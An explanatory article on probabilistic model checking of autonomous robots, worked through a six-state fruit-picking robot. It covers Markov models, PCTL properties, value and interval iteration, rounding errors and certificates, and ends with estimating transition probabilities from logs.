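# Probabilistic model checking of autonomous systems, and its limits when the model is learned from data

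## What probabilistic model checking is and why it is proposed for autonomous systems

Probabilistic model checking uses a mathematical model of a system that behaves partly at random to compute how likely the system is to meet a precisely stated requirement. It is a branch of formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to establish properties of hardware and software. An engineer supplies the requirement, written in a formal logic, and the model, which lists the situations the system can be in and the probabilities of moving between them. A program called a model checker then analyses the whole model and returns a probability, or a yes or no if the requirement sets a threshold for that probability.

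Researchers first used the method on randomised algorithms and network protocols. They later applied it to mobile service robots, spacecraft, drones and robot swarms, according to *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* (Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2023). A survey, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), covers the method's use on software agents, programs in which a large language model chooses the steps.

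### The vocabulary, on a fruit-picking robot

Gerasimou and Zhao (2026), in *Leveraging System-Level Observations to Inform Bayesian Learning of Model Parameters*, model a robot that picks fruit. The robot takes up a position near a fruit and tries to pick it with its arm. After a failed pick it either repositions itself for another try or gives up on that fruit. Their model has six states:

| State | Situation | What comes next |
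|---|---|---|
| s0 | taking up a position | s1 with probability p01, otherwise s3 |
| s1 | picking | s2 with probability p12, otherwise s4 |
| s2 | deciding after a failed pick | s0 with probability p20, otherwise s3 |
| s3 | task failed | s5 |
| s4 | fruit collected | s5 |
| s5 | finished | nothing further |

The modeller divides everything the system can be doing into a finite set of situations, called states. State s1, for instance, stands for the robot reaching for a fruit, whatever the angle of its arm, the light or the size of the fruit. This mapping from real situations to states is called abstraction. A transition probability is the probability of moving from one given state to another in one step. For example, p12 is the probability that a pick fails.

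A Markov chain is a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them. Formally, it is a tuple (S, s0, P, L), where S is the set of states and s0 is the initial state. P gives the transition probability for each pair of states, and the probabilities out of any one state add up to 1. L assigns labels to states, such as "success" to s4. A continuous-time Markov chain uses rates per unit of time instead of probabilities per step, which suits events such as hardware failures.

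Markov chains assume the Markov property, which means that what happens next depends only on the present state, not on how the system reached it. The robot's third try at a fruit therefore has the same chance of success as its first. This assumption keeps the arithmetic simple, because the probability of a path (a sequence of states) is the product of the transition probabilities along it. For example, the path s0, s1, s4, s5, a success at the first try, has probability p01 × (1 − p12). The assumption can easily fail, since a branch that blocks the first try will probably block the second as well. To account for this, a modeller has to add states that record how many tries have failed.

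In the table, the robot's decision at s2 is random, with fixed probabilities. This is how an onlooker would see the robot, but its designer chooses what it does after a failed pick. A Markov decision process (MDP) leaves such choices open. Each state has one or more actions, and the action taken determines the probabilities of the next state. At s2, the actions would be "reposition" and "abandon". *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck et al., 2026) defines a Markov chain as an MDP with one choice per state.

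A policy is a rule for choosing a system's actions, such as "reposition after the first failed pick, abandon after the second". Formally, it maps the path so far to an action. The example policy needs memory because it counts failed picks. A policy that depends only on the current state, such as "always reposition", is called memoryless. Fixing a policy removes every choice from an MDP and leaves a Markov chain.

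The choices in an MDP can represent more than the robot's own decisions. In the tutorial chapter *Probabilistic Model Checking*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker also use them for an attacker's moves, the order in which parallel components run, and unspecified parts of a system. A modeller can therefore include a passer-by without making up a probability for what the passer-by will do.

A property is a requirement written in a temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. A standard choice is probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). In PCTL, P≥0.8 [F success] means that the robot eventually (F) reaches a state labelled "success" with probability at least 0.8. Model checkers also accept the query P=? [F success], which returns the probability itself. Other operators express that something always holds, holds until something else happens, or happens within k steps.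 Gerasimou and Zhao also assign an average duration and energy use to positioning, picking and deciding, so a checker can calculate the expected time and energy for the whole task.

*Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes aleatoric uncertainty, which is chance in the system itself, from epistemic uncertainty, which is ignorance that more data could reduce. If the same force is applied to the same car twice, the car will reach slightly different speeds because of aleatoric uncertainty. If engineers know only that the car's mass lies between 950 and 1,050 kg, their uncertainty is epistemic, and better scales would reduce it. The fruit-picking robot involves both kinds. Whether the next pick fails is a matter of chance, which p12 describes. The engineers do not know the value of p12, but they can estimate it more precisely from a thousand recorded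 picks than from ten. An ordinary Markov chain can represent the chance of failure but not the engineers' uncertainty about p12, because every transition probability has to be a single number.

### Why ask how likely failure is

No robot that works among people, on unreliable hardware, can meet a requirement of the form "never fail". In *Probabilistic Model Checking*, a survey of applications, Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025) write that robotics needs models with probabilities because people and unknown obstacles get in the way, and sensors and actuators are imperfect. A yes-or-no check against "never fail" gives the same "no" for a robot that fails on one mission in ten and for one that fails on one in ten million. Anyone deciding whether to deploy a robot needs to know how likely it is to fail.

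Safety standards already set requirements of this form. As Zhao and colleagues point out, the standard IEC 61508 grades a safety function by its probability of failing when it is needed: between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 for level 1, between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 for level 2, and so on. Such a requirement translates almost directly into PCTL.

The argument is strongest for robots in places that people cannot reach. Zhao and colleagues consider robots that inspect the mooring chains of offshore wind turbines or repair nuclear reactors. Operators can hardly communicate with such a robot, a mistake endangers the installation as well as the robot, and many of the tasks come up only once, so there is little past experience to draw on. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the robot must keep verifying during the mission that it can still finish safely. It may be possible to rerun a model-checking calculation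 halfway through a dive, when a test campaign cannot be repeated.

The first advantage of the calculation is that it covers every path in the model. The fruit-picking model has infinitely many paths, because the robot can go round the loop from s0 to s2 any number of times. The checker solves equations whose solution accounts for all of them, however improbable, rather than trying them one by one. Checking this thoroughly has exposed mistakes by experts. When researchers used the model checker PRISM on a scheme for building reliable circuits out of unreliable logic gates, they found an error in an earlier mathematical analysis of it. According to Kwiatkowska and colleagues, the error could make the circuits look either more or less reliable than they were.

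Coverage also lets engineers calculate a figure for a whole system from what they know about its parts. A 2025 survey by Kwiatkowska and colleagues describes a case in which researchers at the engineering company ABB used Markov chains to evaluate the reliability of an industrial control system with more than 100 components. Measuring the failure rate directly would have been slow, because they would have had to wait for the whole system to fail enough times.

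The other main attraction of probabilistic model checking is how it handles choices. Suppose, for illustration, that positioning succeeds with probability 0.9 and a pick fails with probability 0.3. A robot that always abandons the fruit after a failed pick succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, while one that always repositions succeeds with probability 0.86. Every other policy falls between these two. If a farm worker with unknown habits made the decision at s2 by remote control, 0.63 would be the figure to use for planning, because the probability of success would be at least that high whatever the worker did.

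If the designer controls the decision, the same model can be used to choose a policy. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2022) distinguishes verification, which establishes that a property holds under all policies, from synthesis, which finds one policy under which it holds. With the illustrative numbers, "success with probability at least 0.8" does not hold under all policies, but it does hold under a policy that allows one retry. The robot succeeds at the first try with probability 0.63, or gets into position, fails the pick (0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27) and succeeds at the second try, which gives 0.63 + 0.27 × 0.63 = 0.8001. The same computation gives the designer both the policy and a bound on its behaviour. Where some choices belong to the robot and others to an opponent or a human operator, Kwiatkowska and colleagues use stochastic games, which extend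 MDPs to several players.

Models of complex systems quickly become too large for a computer to handle, and Kwiatkowska and colleagues call efficiency a major limitation. They also concede that none of the models they survey can represent agents that learn and adapt, which is a problem because many autonomous systems now do.

### Testing, simulation and ordinary model checking

Webster, Western and colleagues (2016), in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, compared three verification methods on a single task, in which the robot BERT 2 hands an object to a human co-worker. They analysed a probabilistic model in PRISM, ran the robot's real code in a simulator with a simulated person, and experimented with the physical robot. In general, they found a trade-off between realism and coverage.

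Physical experiments are the most realistic way to test an autonomous system because they include details a modeller might forget, such as a slippery object or an impatient volunteer. They are also slow and expensive, and some cannot be run because they would put people at risk. They show only what happened in the cases tried. A fault that occurs in one mission in a thousand has roughly a 90% chance of not appearing in a hundred test missions.

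Simulation allows more runs but loses some realism. It can include physical dynamics that are hard to express in a finite set of states, and it can run the actual software, but it covers only a sample of the possible runs. A variant called statistical model checking simulates a probabilistic model many times and reports an estimate with a statistical guarantee of its accuracy. Kwiatkowska and colleagues consider it particularly suited to Markov chains without open choices and to properties over a limited time. Open choices are difficult for any sampling method because the simulator has to pick an action at each choice, and nothing ensures that it picks the worst action.

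Webster and colleagues found that the three kinds of evidence did not match at first. They corrected the models and the written requirements repeatedly until the results matched. This suggests that first drafts of formal models can contain errors, and it is a good argument for using model checking alongside testing rather than in place of it. Model checking also depends on testing, because the probabilities in a model often come from tests of the system's parts.

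Ordinary, non-probabilistic model checking also covers every possible run, but it establishes only whether a property holds on all of them. If the property fails, the checker produces a counterexample, which is a run that violates it. In the fruit-picking model, "every run ends in success" is false, and the counterexample is a run in which positioning fails. This result is correct but of little use. The property "the robot never picks before it has taken up a position" is true, and ordinary model checking is the better tool for establishing this. The result depends only on which transitions exist, so errors in the probabilities cannot affect it.

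Violations are also harder to explain in probabilistic model checking. Kwiatkowska and colleagues note that a single path is generally not enough to refute a probabilistic property. For example, the policy that always abandons after a failed pick violates the requirement that the task fail with probability at most 0.3. The task fails through bad positioning with probability 0.1 and through a failed pick with probability 0.27. Neither path exceeds the limit alone, but together they come to 0.37. In a model with millions of states, the list of paths needed to show a violation can be very long and may not help an engineer work out what to fix.

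Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, apply ordinary model checking only to the robot's decision-making program and leave out its surroundings. Such programs explicitly store information about the world, which the field calls beliefs. Dennis and colleagues verify that the agent never believes that something bad happens, whatever combination of sensor inputs arrives, rather than that nothing bad ever happens. They aim to show that the program never deliberately selects an option that is unsafe according to its own information. They prefer this to modelling the real world because they think no model can capture its behaviour exhaustively. The guarantee covers decisions and not their effects, so a robot with a faulty camera can satisfy it and still hit someone. Probabilistic model checking does address effects,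 but to do so it needs the kind of model of the surroundings that Dennis and colleagues distrust.

### From randomised algorithms to robot policies

Model checking dates from the early 1980s, when Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson, and independently Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis, showed how a computer could check a finite model against a temporal formula. Probabilistic versions followed within the decade. According to the 2025 survey by Kwiatkowska and colleagues, they were meant to prove randomised algorithms correct, which had proved difficult when several processes run at once. Hansson and Jonsson proposed the temporal logic PCTL for Markov chains, and Bianco and de Alfaro extended it to MDPs in 1995. A counterpart for continuous time, CSL, appeared in the late 1990s. Software tools made the theory usable. PRISM became one of the most widely used, and Storm, now about ten years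 old, is known for its speed. Researchers studying the Bluetooth protocol analysed models with more than ten billion states. In 2005 McIver and Morgan used model checking to support a conjecture about the worst case of a self-stabilising network algorithm, which mathematicians proved more than ten years later.

This early work checked whether a finished design met its specification. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe a clear shift in recent years towards computing the controller itself, most plainly in robotics. MDPs were already the common model in automated planning and reinforcement learning, so researchers could borrow from each other's fields, and robots in offices and care homes have since run on policies computed this way. The tools have changed accordingly, and Volk and colleagues describe users who extract the optimal policy from Storm, query it further, revise the model and start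 again.

### A theorem about the model

However an engineer uses the method, the result is proved only for the model, not for the real system. Kwiatkowska and colleagues write that the results are "only as reliable as the model itself", and that this matters especially where the model contains probabilities and times that are hard to measure. The standard theory assumes that the probabilities are precisely known, which Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) call a "restrictive assumption" in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*. Gerasimou and Zhao warn that inaccurate or outdated values yield misleading results, which lead to wrong engineering decisions.

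A small error in an estimated probability can change whether a policy meets its requirement. With a pick failure rate of 0.30, the one-retry policy succeeds with probability 0.8001, just above the required 0.8, but with a rate of 0.31 that probability falls to 0.794. A hundred observed picks are too few to tell the two rates apart. Zhao and colleagues point out that the models are often nonlinear, so the analysis can amplify an error in an estimate.

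The result depends on which states the model includes as well as on its probabilities. Gerasimou and Zhao's model has no state for a broken branch, so no calculation on it can give a broken branch a probability above zero, however carefully someone measures p01 and p12. The result applies to the real robot only as far as the model's states, transitions and probabilities match the robot's behaviour.

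## Building a model and computing a verdict

To verify the fruit-picking robot, an engineer has to choose the states and the kind of model, write the requirement as a formula, run the computation and interpret the output. The engineer may have to repeat these steps several times because they depend on each other. For example, the engineer can't check a requirement about the battery until the states record its charge.

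The six-state model of Gerasimou and Zhao needs only three probabilities: a (p01) that positioning succeeds, b (p12) that a pick fails, and c (p20) that the robot retries after a failed pick. Suppose recorded trials give a = 0.95 and b = 0.30, the designer has set c = 0.80, and the grower wants the robot to collect a fruit with probability at least 0.85.

### Choosing the states

The states have to record everything the requirement refers to and everything that changes the probabilities of what happens next. Six states are enough to check "the robot collects the fruit", but more are needed to check "the battery never falls below 10%" or to model a robot whose second pick fails more often than its first.

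Each addition to the model multiplies the number of states. Recording the battery's charge in 100 levels turns 6 states into as many as 600, and adding a counter for zero to three failed picks raises the maximum to 2,400. Ten six-state robots together have 6^10 joint states, about 60 million. This growth is called state-space explosion, and it is the main reason to record the battery in ten levels rather than a hundred if ten are enough.

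The engineer declares variables in the input language of a tool such as PRISM and writes rules for how they change, for example "when picking, go to 'collected' with probability 0.7 and to 'deciding' with probability 0.3". The tool then generates every state, or combination of variable values, that the system can reach from its initial state. This saves the engineer from writing out what may be millions of states by hand.

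### Choosing the kind of model

The choice of model depends on who makes decisions, what they can observe and whether real time matters. The complexity results below are for computing the probability of eventually reaching a given set of states. Those for the last four models come from the review by Kwiatkowska and colleagues.

| Model | Suits | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete-time Markov chain | known probabilities at every branch, time counted in steps | one linear equation per state |
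| Continuous-time Markov chain | events at random moments, such as faults | the same, but more if there is a deadline |
| Markov decision process | open choices, all on one side | polynomial in the number of states |
| Partially observable MDP | open choices by a system that cannot see its exact state | no general algorithm, only bounds |
| Turn-based stochastic game | opposed sides that move in turn | in NP ∩ coNP, a class containing problems with no known fast algorithm |
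| Concurrent stochastic game | sides that move at the same time | a small optimisation problem for every state in every iteration |

In a continuous-time chain, the system stays in a state for an exponentially distributed time and then moves to each possible successor with a probability proportional to its rate. This suits hardware failures but not an arm movement that always takes two seconds, because an exponential time with a mean of two seconds is shorter than 0.2 seconds almost one time in ten. Probabilistic timed automata handle fixed durations by adding clocks to an MDP, and tools convert them into a finite model before solving them. Checking a deadline in a continuous-time chain also takes extra computation, because the usual method needs a number of steps roughly proportional to the deadline multiplied by the fastest rate.

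A partially observable MDP (POMDP) is much harder to analyse than an ordinary one. Kwiatkowska and colleagues give the example of a robot on a grid of six squares that has to reach a goal while avoiding a hazard, and cannot tell two of the squares apart. No memoryless policy can succeed. A policy that goes east twice and then south can, because going east twice makes it more likely that the robot is in the right square before it turns. In general, the policy has to act on a belief, which assigns a probability to each state the robot might be in, and there are infinitely many beliefs. Whether any policy can reach a target with a given probability is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can answer the question in every case. Tools compute lower and upper bounds from a finite grid of beliefs, or limit how much memory the policy may use.

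Analyzing an MDP means resolving all its choices toward the same objective. If a robot's moves and a passer-by's moves are both open choices in one MDP, the maximum probability of success is computed as if the passer-by helps, and the minimum as if both make the worst possible moves. A designer who wants to know what the robot can guarantee against any passer-by needs a game. Turn-based games can be solved with much the same algorithms as MDPs. A concurrent game requires solving a linear program for each state in each iteration or, if the players have separate goals that are not directly opposed, finding all the equilibria of a small game.

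With a fixed retry probability of 0.80, the fruit-picking robot needs only a discrete-time chain.

### Writing the property

A PCTL requirement has the form P⋈p [path formula], where ⋈ is <, ≤, ≥ or >, and p is a probability. Path formulas use three basic operators: X φ (φ holds in the next state), φ U ψ (ψ eventually holds, and φ holds until then) and φ U≤k ψ (the same, within k steps). F φ ("eventually φ") is short for "true U φ", and G φ ("always φ") is short for "not F not φ". Here φ and ψ stand for labels, combinations of labels, or further P formulas. Tools add an operator R for expected rewards, which can represent any quantity that accumulates, such as time or energy.

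The grower's requirement is P≥0.85 [F success]. Some formulas for the robot and their values follow. The third uses Gerasimou and Zhao's assumption that positioning takes one second, picking two and deciding three.

| Formula | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| P=? [F success] | the robot eventually collects the fruit | 0.861 |
| P=? [F≤5 success] | it does so within five steps | 0.817 |
| R(time)=? [F done] | expected time until it finishes | 4.86 s |
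| P=? [¬deciding U success] | it succeeds without a failed pick | 0.665 |

The bound in the second formula counts transitions of the model, not seconds. Five transitions leave room for exactly two tries.

Some requirements, such as "the robot returns to its dock again and again", written G F docked, nest temporal operators and are expressed in linear temporal logic (LTL). A tool checks such a formula by translating it into an automaton that tracks progress towards satisfying it, then combining the automaton with the model. In the worst case, the time needed to check an MDP grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, but for simple formulas like those in the table it grows only linearly.

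### Computing the probability

The robot's chance of success can be worked out by hand. To succeed on its first try it has to position itself and pick the fruit, which has probability a(1 − b). To go round the loop once and start again, it has to position itself, fail to pick and decide to reposition, which has probability abc. Success after exactly k failed picks therefore has probability (abc)^k × a(1 − b). Adding these up for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on gives a geometric series with the sum

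P(success) = a(1 − b) / (1 − abc).

With the example's numbers this is 0.665 / 0.772 = 0.861, which meets the requirement of 0.85.

This derivation relies on the probability of reaching a goal being the sum of the probabilities of all finite paths that end when they first reach it. In *Path Abstraction for Markov Reward Models*, Hartmanns and Modderman (2026) used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to build a computer-checked theory of Markov chains based on such sums. They proved that the sums converge, including those for expected rewards, and verified a procedure that simplifies a chain group by group without changing its probability of reaching the goal. Applying the procedure to all the non-goal states at once amounts to model checking, while applying it in well-chosen stages can find a small set of paths that explains why a requirement fails. The verified version is still abstract and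 has yet to be turned into fast code.

To set up the equations that a model checker solves, let x0, x1 and x2 be the probabilities of eventual success from s0, s1 and s2. Then

x0 = a·x1, x1 = (1 − b) + b·x2, x2 = c·x0.

Before solving these, the tool searches the model's graph for states from which success is certain or impossible. It assigns probability 1 to s4 and 0 to s3 and s5. The search uses only which transitions exist, so it involves no rounding.

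For the remaining states the most common method is value iteration. The tool starts with 0 for every unknown and repeatedly replaces each value by the right-hand side of its equation. If it updates s2, then s1, then s0, and uses each new value immediately, the results are:

| Sweep | x2 | x1 | x0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.7000 | 0.6650 |
| 2 | 0.5320 | 0.8596 | 0.8166 |
| 3 | 0.6533 | 0.8960 | 0.8512 |
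| 4 | 0.6810 | 0.9043 | 0.8591 |
| 5 | 0.6873 | 0.9062 | 0.8609 |
| limit | 0.6891 | 0.9067 | 0.8614 |

Each sweep replaces the current value x of x0 with 0.665 + 0.228x, and the value after n sweeps is the probability of success within n tries. The values can only rise towards the true answer, so each is a lower bound. Ignoring rounding error, three sweeps are enough to prove that the robot meets the requirement.

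Using new values immediately is called Gauss-Seidel value iteration. The basic version computes each sweep entirely from the previous sweep's values, and would need three sweeps here for every one in the table. Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2011), in *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, compared the two on eight problems. Gauss-Seidel was faster on all of them, and almost twice as fast on the slowest problem, which took 638 seconds with the basic version.

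The two main alternatives to value iteration are linear programming and policy iteration. Linear programming gives exact answers and has the best theoretical guarantee, but *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) reports that it often performs worse than other methods on models with more than a few thousand states. Policy iteration starts with any policy, computes its probabilities, switches to a better action wherever there is one, and repeats until nothing improves. Value iteration and its variants remain the default in PRISM and Storm.

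### Leaving the retry open

Now suppose the designer leaves the choice between "reposition" and "abandon" open, which makes the model an MDP. Only the third equation changes. Repositioning leads to success with probability x0 and abandoning with probability 0, so x2 = max(x0, 0) for the highest probability of success and x2 = min(x0, 0) for the lowest.

The maximum probability of success is 0.665 / (1 − 0.285) = 0.930, from always repositioning, and the minimum is 0.665, from always abandoning. Verification covers every policy, and the minimum is below 0.85, so the formula P≥0.85 [F success] is false for this MDP. For synthesis, the designer asks for Pmax=? [F success], and the tool can also return the policy that achieves the maximum. When the goal is to reach a target, some best policy is always memoryless and never randomises, so the tool needs to store only one action per state.

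Always repositioning also takes longest, averaging 5.25 seconds per fruit against 3.76 for always abandoning. Multi-objective model checking handles such conflicts between success and speed. The designer might ask for the highest probability of success with an expected time of at most five seconds. That probability is 0.885, achieved by a policy that repositions with probability 0.874 after a failed pick. Randomising helps here, because the best non-randomised policy within the same time limit allows one retry and succeeds with probability 0.855. Tools can also plot the whole trade-off. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe a study of a mobile robot in which researchers traded collision avoidance against reaching the target and saving energy.

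### One formula for many values

Parametric model checking leaves some probabilities as letters and returns the answer as a formula. It can do this by removing states one at a time. Removing s2 gives s1 a direct transition back to s0 with probability bc. Removing s1 then gives s0 a transition to itself with probability abc and one to success with probability a(1 − b). Removing the loop at s0 divides a(1 − b) by 1 − abc, which produces the formula derived above.

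The slow symbolic work of deriving the formulas happens once, and evaluating them for new values then takes microseconds. Gerasimou and Zhao use this to search for probability distributions of unknown parameters that fit what experts know about the whole system. Each run tries 2,000 candidates and evaluates the formulas on many sampled values for each one, so calling a model checker for every evaluation would be much slower.

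An engineer can also solve the formula for whichever parameter is uncertain. With a and c as above, the robot meets the requirement as long as b is at most 0.329. With a and b as above, c has to be at least 0.764.

Extracting a formula may be impossible for complicated models or properties, in which case Gerasimou and Zhao run the model checker repeatedly instead. A formula may also stop applying when a probability is set to exactly 0 or 1, because this removes transitions that were present when the formula was derived. In the robot example, the formula gives 0/0 when a, b and c are all 1, although the robot's chance of success is 0 because it goes round the loop forever.

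### When value iteration stops too early

Value iteration usually stops when no value changes by more than a small threshold, often 10⁻⁶, from one iteration to the next. But a small change does not guarantee that the answer is close to the true value. In an example from Forejt and colleagues, the true probability is 0.75 and the threshold is 0.001, and the procedure stops with an error of 0.0015.

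The error can be far larger than that. Suppose an inspection robot is modelled with one step per second. In each second, its mission ends in a breakdown with probability 1 in 10 million, ends in a safe return with probability 4 in 10 million, and otherwise continues. The probability that the mission eventually ends in a breakdown is 0.2. Value iteration starts at 0 and reaches 0.0000001 after one step. Because the change is less than 10⁻⁶, the tool stops and reports 0.0000001 as the probability of a breakdown.

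Measuring the change relative to the current value helps, but not enough. With a relative threshold of 10⁻⁶, the tool stops after about 810,000 steps at 0.067, a third of the true probability. In a simple loop that continues with probability r, the remaining error is r/(1 − r) times the last change. This factor is 0.3 for the fruit-picking robot, which soon leaves its loop, but about two million for the inspection robot. Such large errors occur in models with short time steps and rare failures, which are common in safety work.

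Haddad and Monmege drew attention to the problem in 2014. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025) write in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* that the result can be arbitrarily wrong however small the threshold is, whether it is absolute or relative.

### Bounds from both sides

Interval iteration runs value iteration twice, once from below, starting at 0, and once from above, starting at 1, and stops when the two results are close enough. For the fruit-picking robot, the run from above gives 0.893, 0.869, 0.863 and so on. After three sweeps the true probability lies between 0.851 and 0.863, so the error is at most the gap between the two results.

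The method needs a preprocessing step if the system can stay in part of the model forever. Suppose the robot can also wait at s2. The equation for the maximum becomes x2 = max(x0, x2, 0), which allows false solutions such as x2 = 1, x1 = 1 and x0 = 0.95. The iteration from above gets stuck there instead of reaching the true value of 0.930. Tools avoid this by first finding such regions, called end components, and merging each into a single state without the internal loop.

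Interval iteration can also be slow. For the inspection robot, it would take about 28 million iterations to narrow the gap to 10⁻⁶. Quatmann and Katoen (2018), in *Sound Value Iteration*, proposed a method that also tracks how much probability is still undecided. After one second, 5 in 10 million missions have ended, a fifth of them in a breakdown. The missions still running are back in the starting state, so the same fraction applies to them, which gives the answer of 0.2 immediately. In a larger model, the fraction differs from state to state, and its smallest and largest values provide the bounds.

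*Optimistic Value Iteration* (Hartmanns and Kaminski, 2019) introduced a method of the same name that guesses an upper bound and tests it. The tool runs ordinary value iteration, adds a little to the result and applies one more sweep. If no value rises, the guess is a genuine upper bound. For the fruit-picking robot, a guess of 0.862 becomes 0.665 + 0.228 × 0.862 = 0.8615, so it passes. A guess of 0.861 becomes 0.8613 and fails. In theory the method might never finish, but it finished on every applicable model in a standard benchmark collection, and it is easy to add to a tool that already has value iteration. Hartmanns and Kaminski concluded that model checkers had "no more excuse" for not trying to produce sound results. Engineers should still check which method a tool uses, since the default may not be sound.

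### Rounding errors, bugs and certificates

Even a sound method can give a wrong answer in floating-point arithmetic. Standard double-precision numbers carry about 16 significant digits, and each operation may round its result. For example, 0.1 + 0.2 comes to slightly more than 0.3. If a system can fail in two mutually exclusive ways, with probabilities 0.1 and 0.2, it therefore appears to violate a limit of 0.3 on its total probability of failure.

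Small probabilities are more vulnerable to rounding error, particularly if the engineer computes the probability of success and subtracts it from 1. A failure probability of 10⁻¹² keeps only about four correct digits after the subtraction, and one of 10⁻¹⁷ becomes 0. Computing P=? [F failure] directly is safer. An absolute error of 10⁻⁶ is also too large to show whether a failure probability is below a threshold of 10⁻⁷. A relative error bound avoids that problem.

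Processors can round in a chosen direction. If the tool always rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, rounding can widen the interval but cannot push the true value outside it. Kohlen and colleagues used this principle to implement interval iteration and proved the implementation correct in Isabelle/HOL, from the mathematics of MDPs down to low-level code. Paper proofs and hand-written programs can contain errors that are hard to notice. The published pseudocode for sound value iteration had an omission that caused problems on only 1 of 78 benchmark models, and an existing implementation of interval iteration for expected rewards failed to converge on some inputs.

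The verified program matched the speed of unverified versions, although verified programs have often been orders of magnitude slower. Kohlen and colleagues ran it on 49 benchmark problems with 1 million to 100 million states, and it reached the required precision on all of them. The proof does not cover the parts of the tool that read the input, build the model and merge end components, so a bug there could still produce a wrong answer.

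Another approach is to leave the model checker unverified and check each answer. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, have the tool output a certificate, a set of numbers from which a much simpler program can confirm the result. For an upper bound the certificate is one value per state, and the test is that a single update raises none of them. The values x0 = 0.862, x1 = 0.907 and x2 = 0.690 pass for the fruit-picking chain, as anyone can confirm with a pocket calculator:

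- 0.95 × 0.907 = 0.86165, at most 0.862
- 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.690 = 0.907, at most 0.907
- 0.8 × 0.862 = 0.6896, at most 0.690

A lower-bound certificate must pass an arithmetic test: the update must not reduce any value. The values 0.860, 0.906 and 0.688 pass. The certificate must also give each state a finite distance to the goal, which rules out the false solution in the model with waiting. That solution's values pass the arithmetic test, but the only action that supports x2 = 1 is waiting, which never leads to a fruit.

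Chatterjee and colleagues added certificates to Storm and wrote a formally verified checker that uses exact fractions. Their two best methods together solved and certified 396 of 447 benchmark problems. Ordinary interval iteration produced many invalid certificates because of rounding, and directed rounding produced fewer. With exact policy iteration, generating a certificate typically took up to twice as long as plain model checking, and with interval iteration it took 1.5 to 4 times as long. The certificates also exposed bugs in the new code during development. In work by other researchers, *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) develops certificates for requirements with several objectives, and *Towards Actionable Strategy Certificates in Stochastic Parity Games* (2026) develops them for games.

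A certificate is worth the extra time for a decision about safety if the model is small enough. Generating one usually took less than a minute for models with up to 100,000 states. For models with more than 10 million, it usually exceeded the 15-minute limit.

### How model size affects the computation

The number of states is a poor guide to how long a computation will take. These are some of the times that Forejt and colleagues measured in 2011 for basic value iteration on models of network protocols and distributed algorithms:

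| Model | States | Iterations | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised consensus | 166,016 | 90,861 | 638 s |
| FireWire, with a deadline | 530,965 | 621 | 5.7 s |
| Access to a shared channel | 1,460,287 | 59 | 0.25 s |
| Assigning network addresses | 1,870,338 | 345 | 16.6 s |

The smallest model took by far the longest to check, because its processes can repeat the same steps many times before they agree. Even a small model of a robot that may retry hundreds of times will be slow to check for the same reason.

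Memory use depends more directly on the model's size. With 64 bits for each stored number, a model with 100 million states and three successors per state takes roughly ten gigabytes. That fits in the memory of a large workstation, but a model of a team of robots with a few more variables each would not. Some tools store the model symbolically, which saves a lot of memory if its structure is regular, and others explore only the parts that matter for the property being checked.

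A more radical remedy is to merge states and check a smaller model. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe turning a large MDP into a smaller stochastic game, in which one player makes the original choices and the other resolves the uncertainty that merging introduced. Solving the game gives a lower and an upper bound on the true probability. If the bounds are too far apart, the method splits some of the merged states and solves the new game. Compositional verification checks components separately and combines the results, but it does not yet work for every kind of model.

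### Reading the result

A sound tool returns an interval, and the engineer compares it with the threshold. An interval from 0.860 to 0.862 shows whether a requirement with a threshold of 0.85 is met. If the threshold lies inside the interval, the result is inconclusive and the computation needs higher precision.

Checking a few simple cases will expose many modelling mistakes. With b = 0 the robot should succeed with probability a, and with c = 0 it should succeed with probability a(1 − b). An unexpected answer of exactly 0 or 1 usually means that a transition is missing or a label is wrong, because the tool finds such answers from the graph alone. The engineer should also read any policy the tool computes, because one that maximises the chance of success and ignores time may keep the robot at one awkward fruit indefinitely.

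The modeller should also check that the formula expresses what the customer meant. The figure of 0.861 is for a single fruit. A grower may expect the robot to pick all ten fruit on a branch, which it will do only 22% of the time if the attempts are independent.

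## Estimating the probabilities from data

A model checker needs a probability for every transition. Modellers have often asked experts for these probabilities, but they can be hard to estimate. As Gerasimou and Zhao point out, an expert may know from experience how often the fruit-picking robot finishes its task, but estimating p12, the probability that a single pick fails, takes much finer knowledge of the robot. For some systems, nobody has an accurate model to start from. *Should We Learn Probabilistic Models for Model Checking?* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2016) gives the chemical reactions in a water treatment plant as an example.

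Many systems already log what they do, so researchers used the logs to estimate transition probabilities. The KAMI framework introduced Bayesian learning of a Markov chain's transition probabilities, and later work extended it to continuous-time chains and to probabilities that change over time. Because a log is finite, every estimate contains some error.

### Counting transitions

The engineer maps each log entry to a state of the model and counts the transitions between states. If the system left state i n_i times and went to state j n_ij of those times, the observed frequency is n_ij / n_i. This is the maximum likelihood estimate, the value that makes the recorded transitions most probable. With 95 successes in 100 positionings and 30 failures in 100 picks, the estimates are a = 0.95 and b = 0.30. The designer sets the retry probability c to 0.80, so it needs no estimate.

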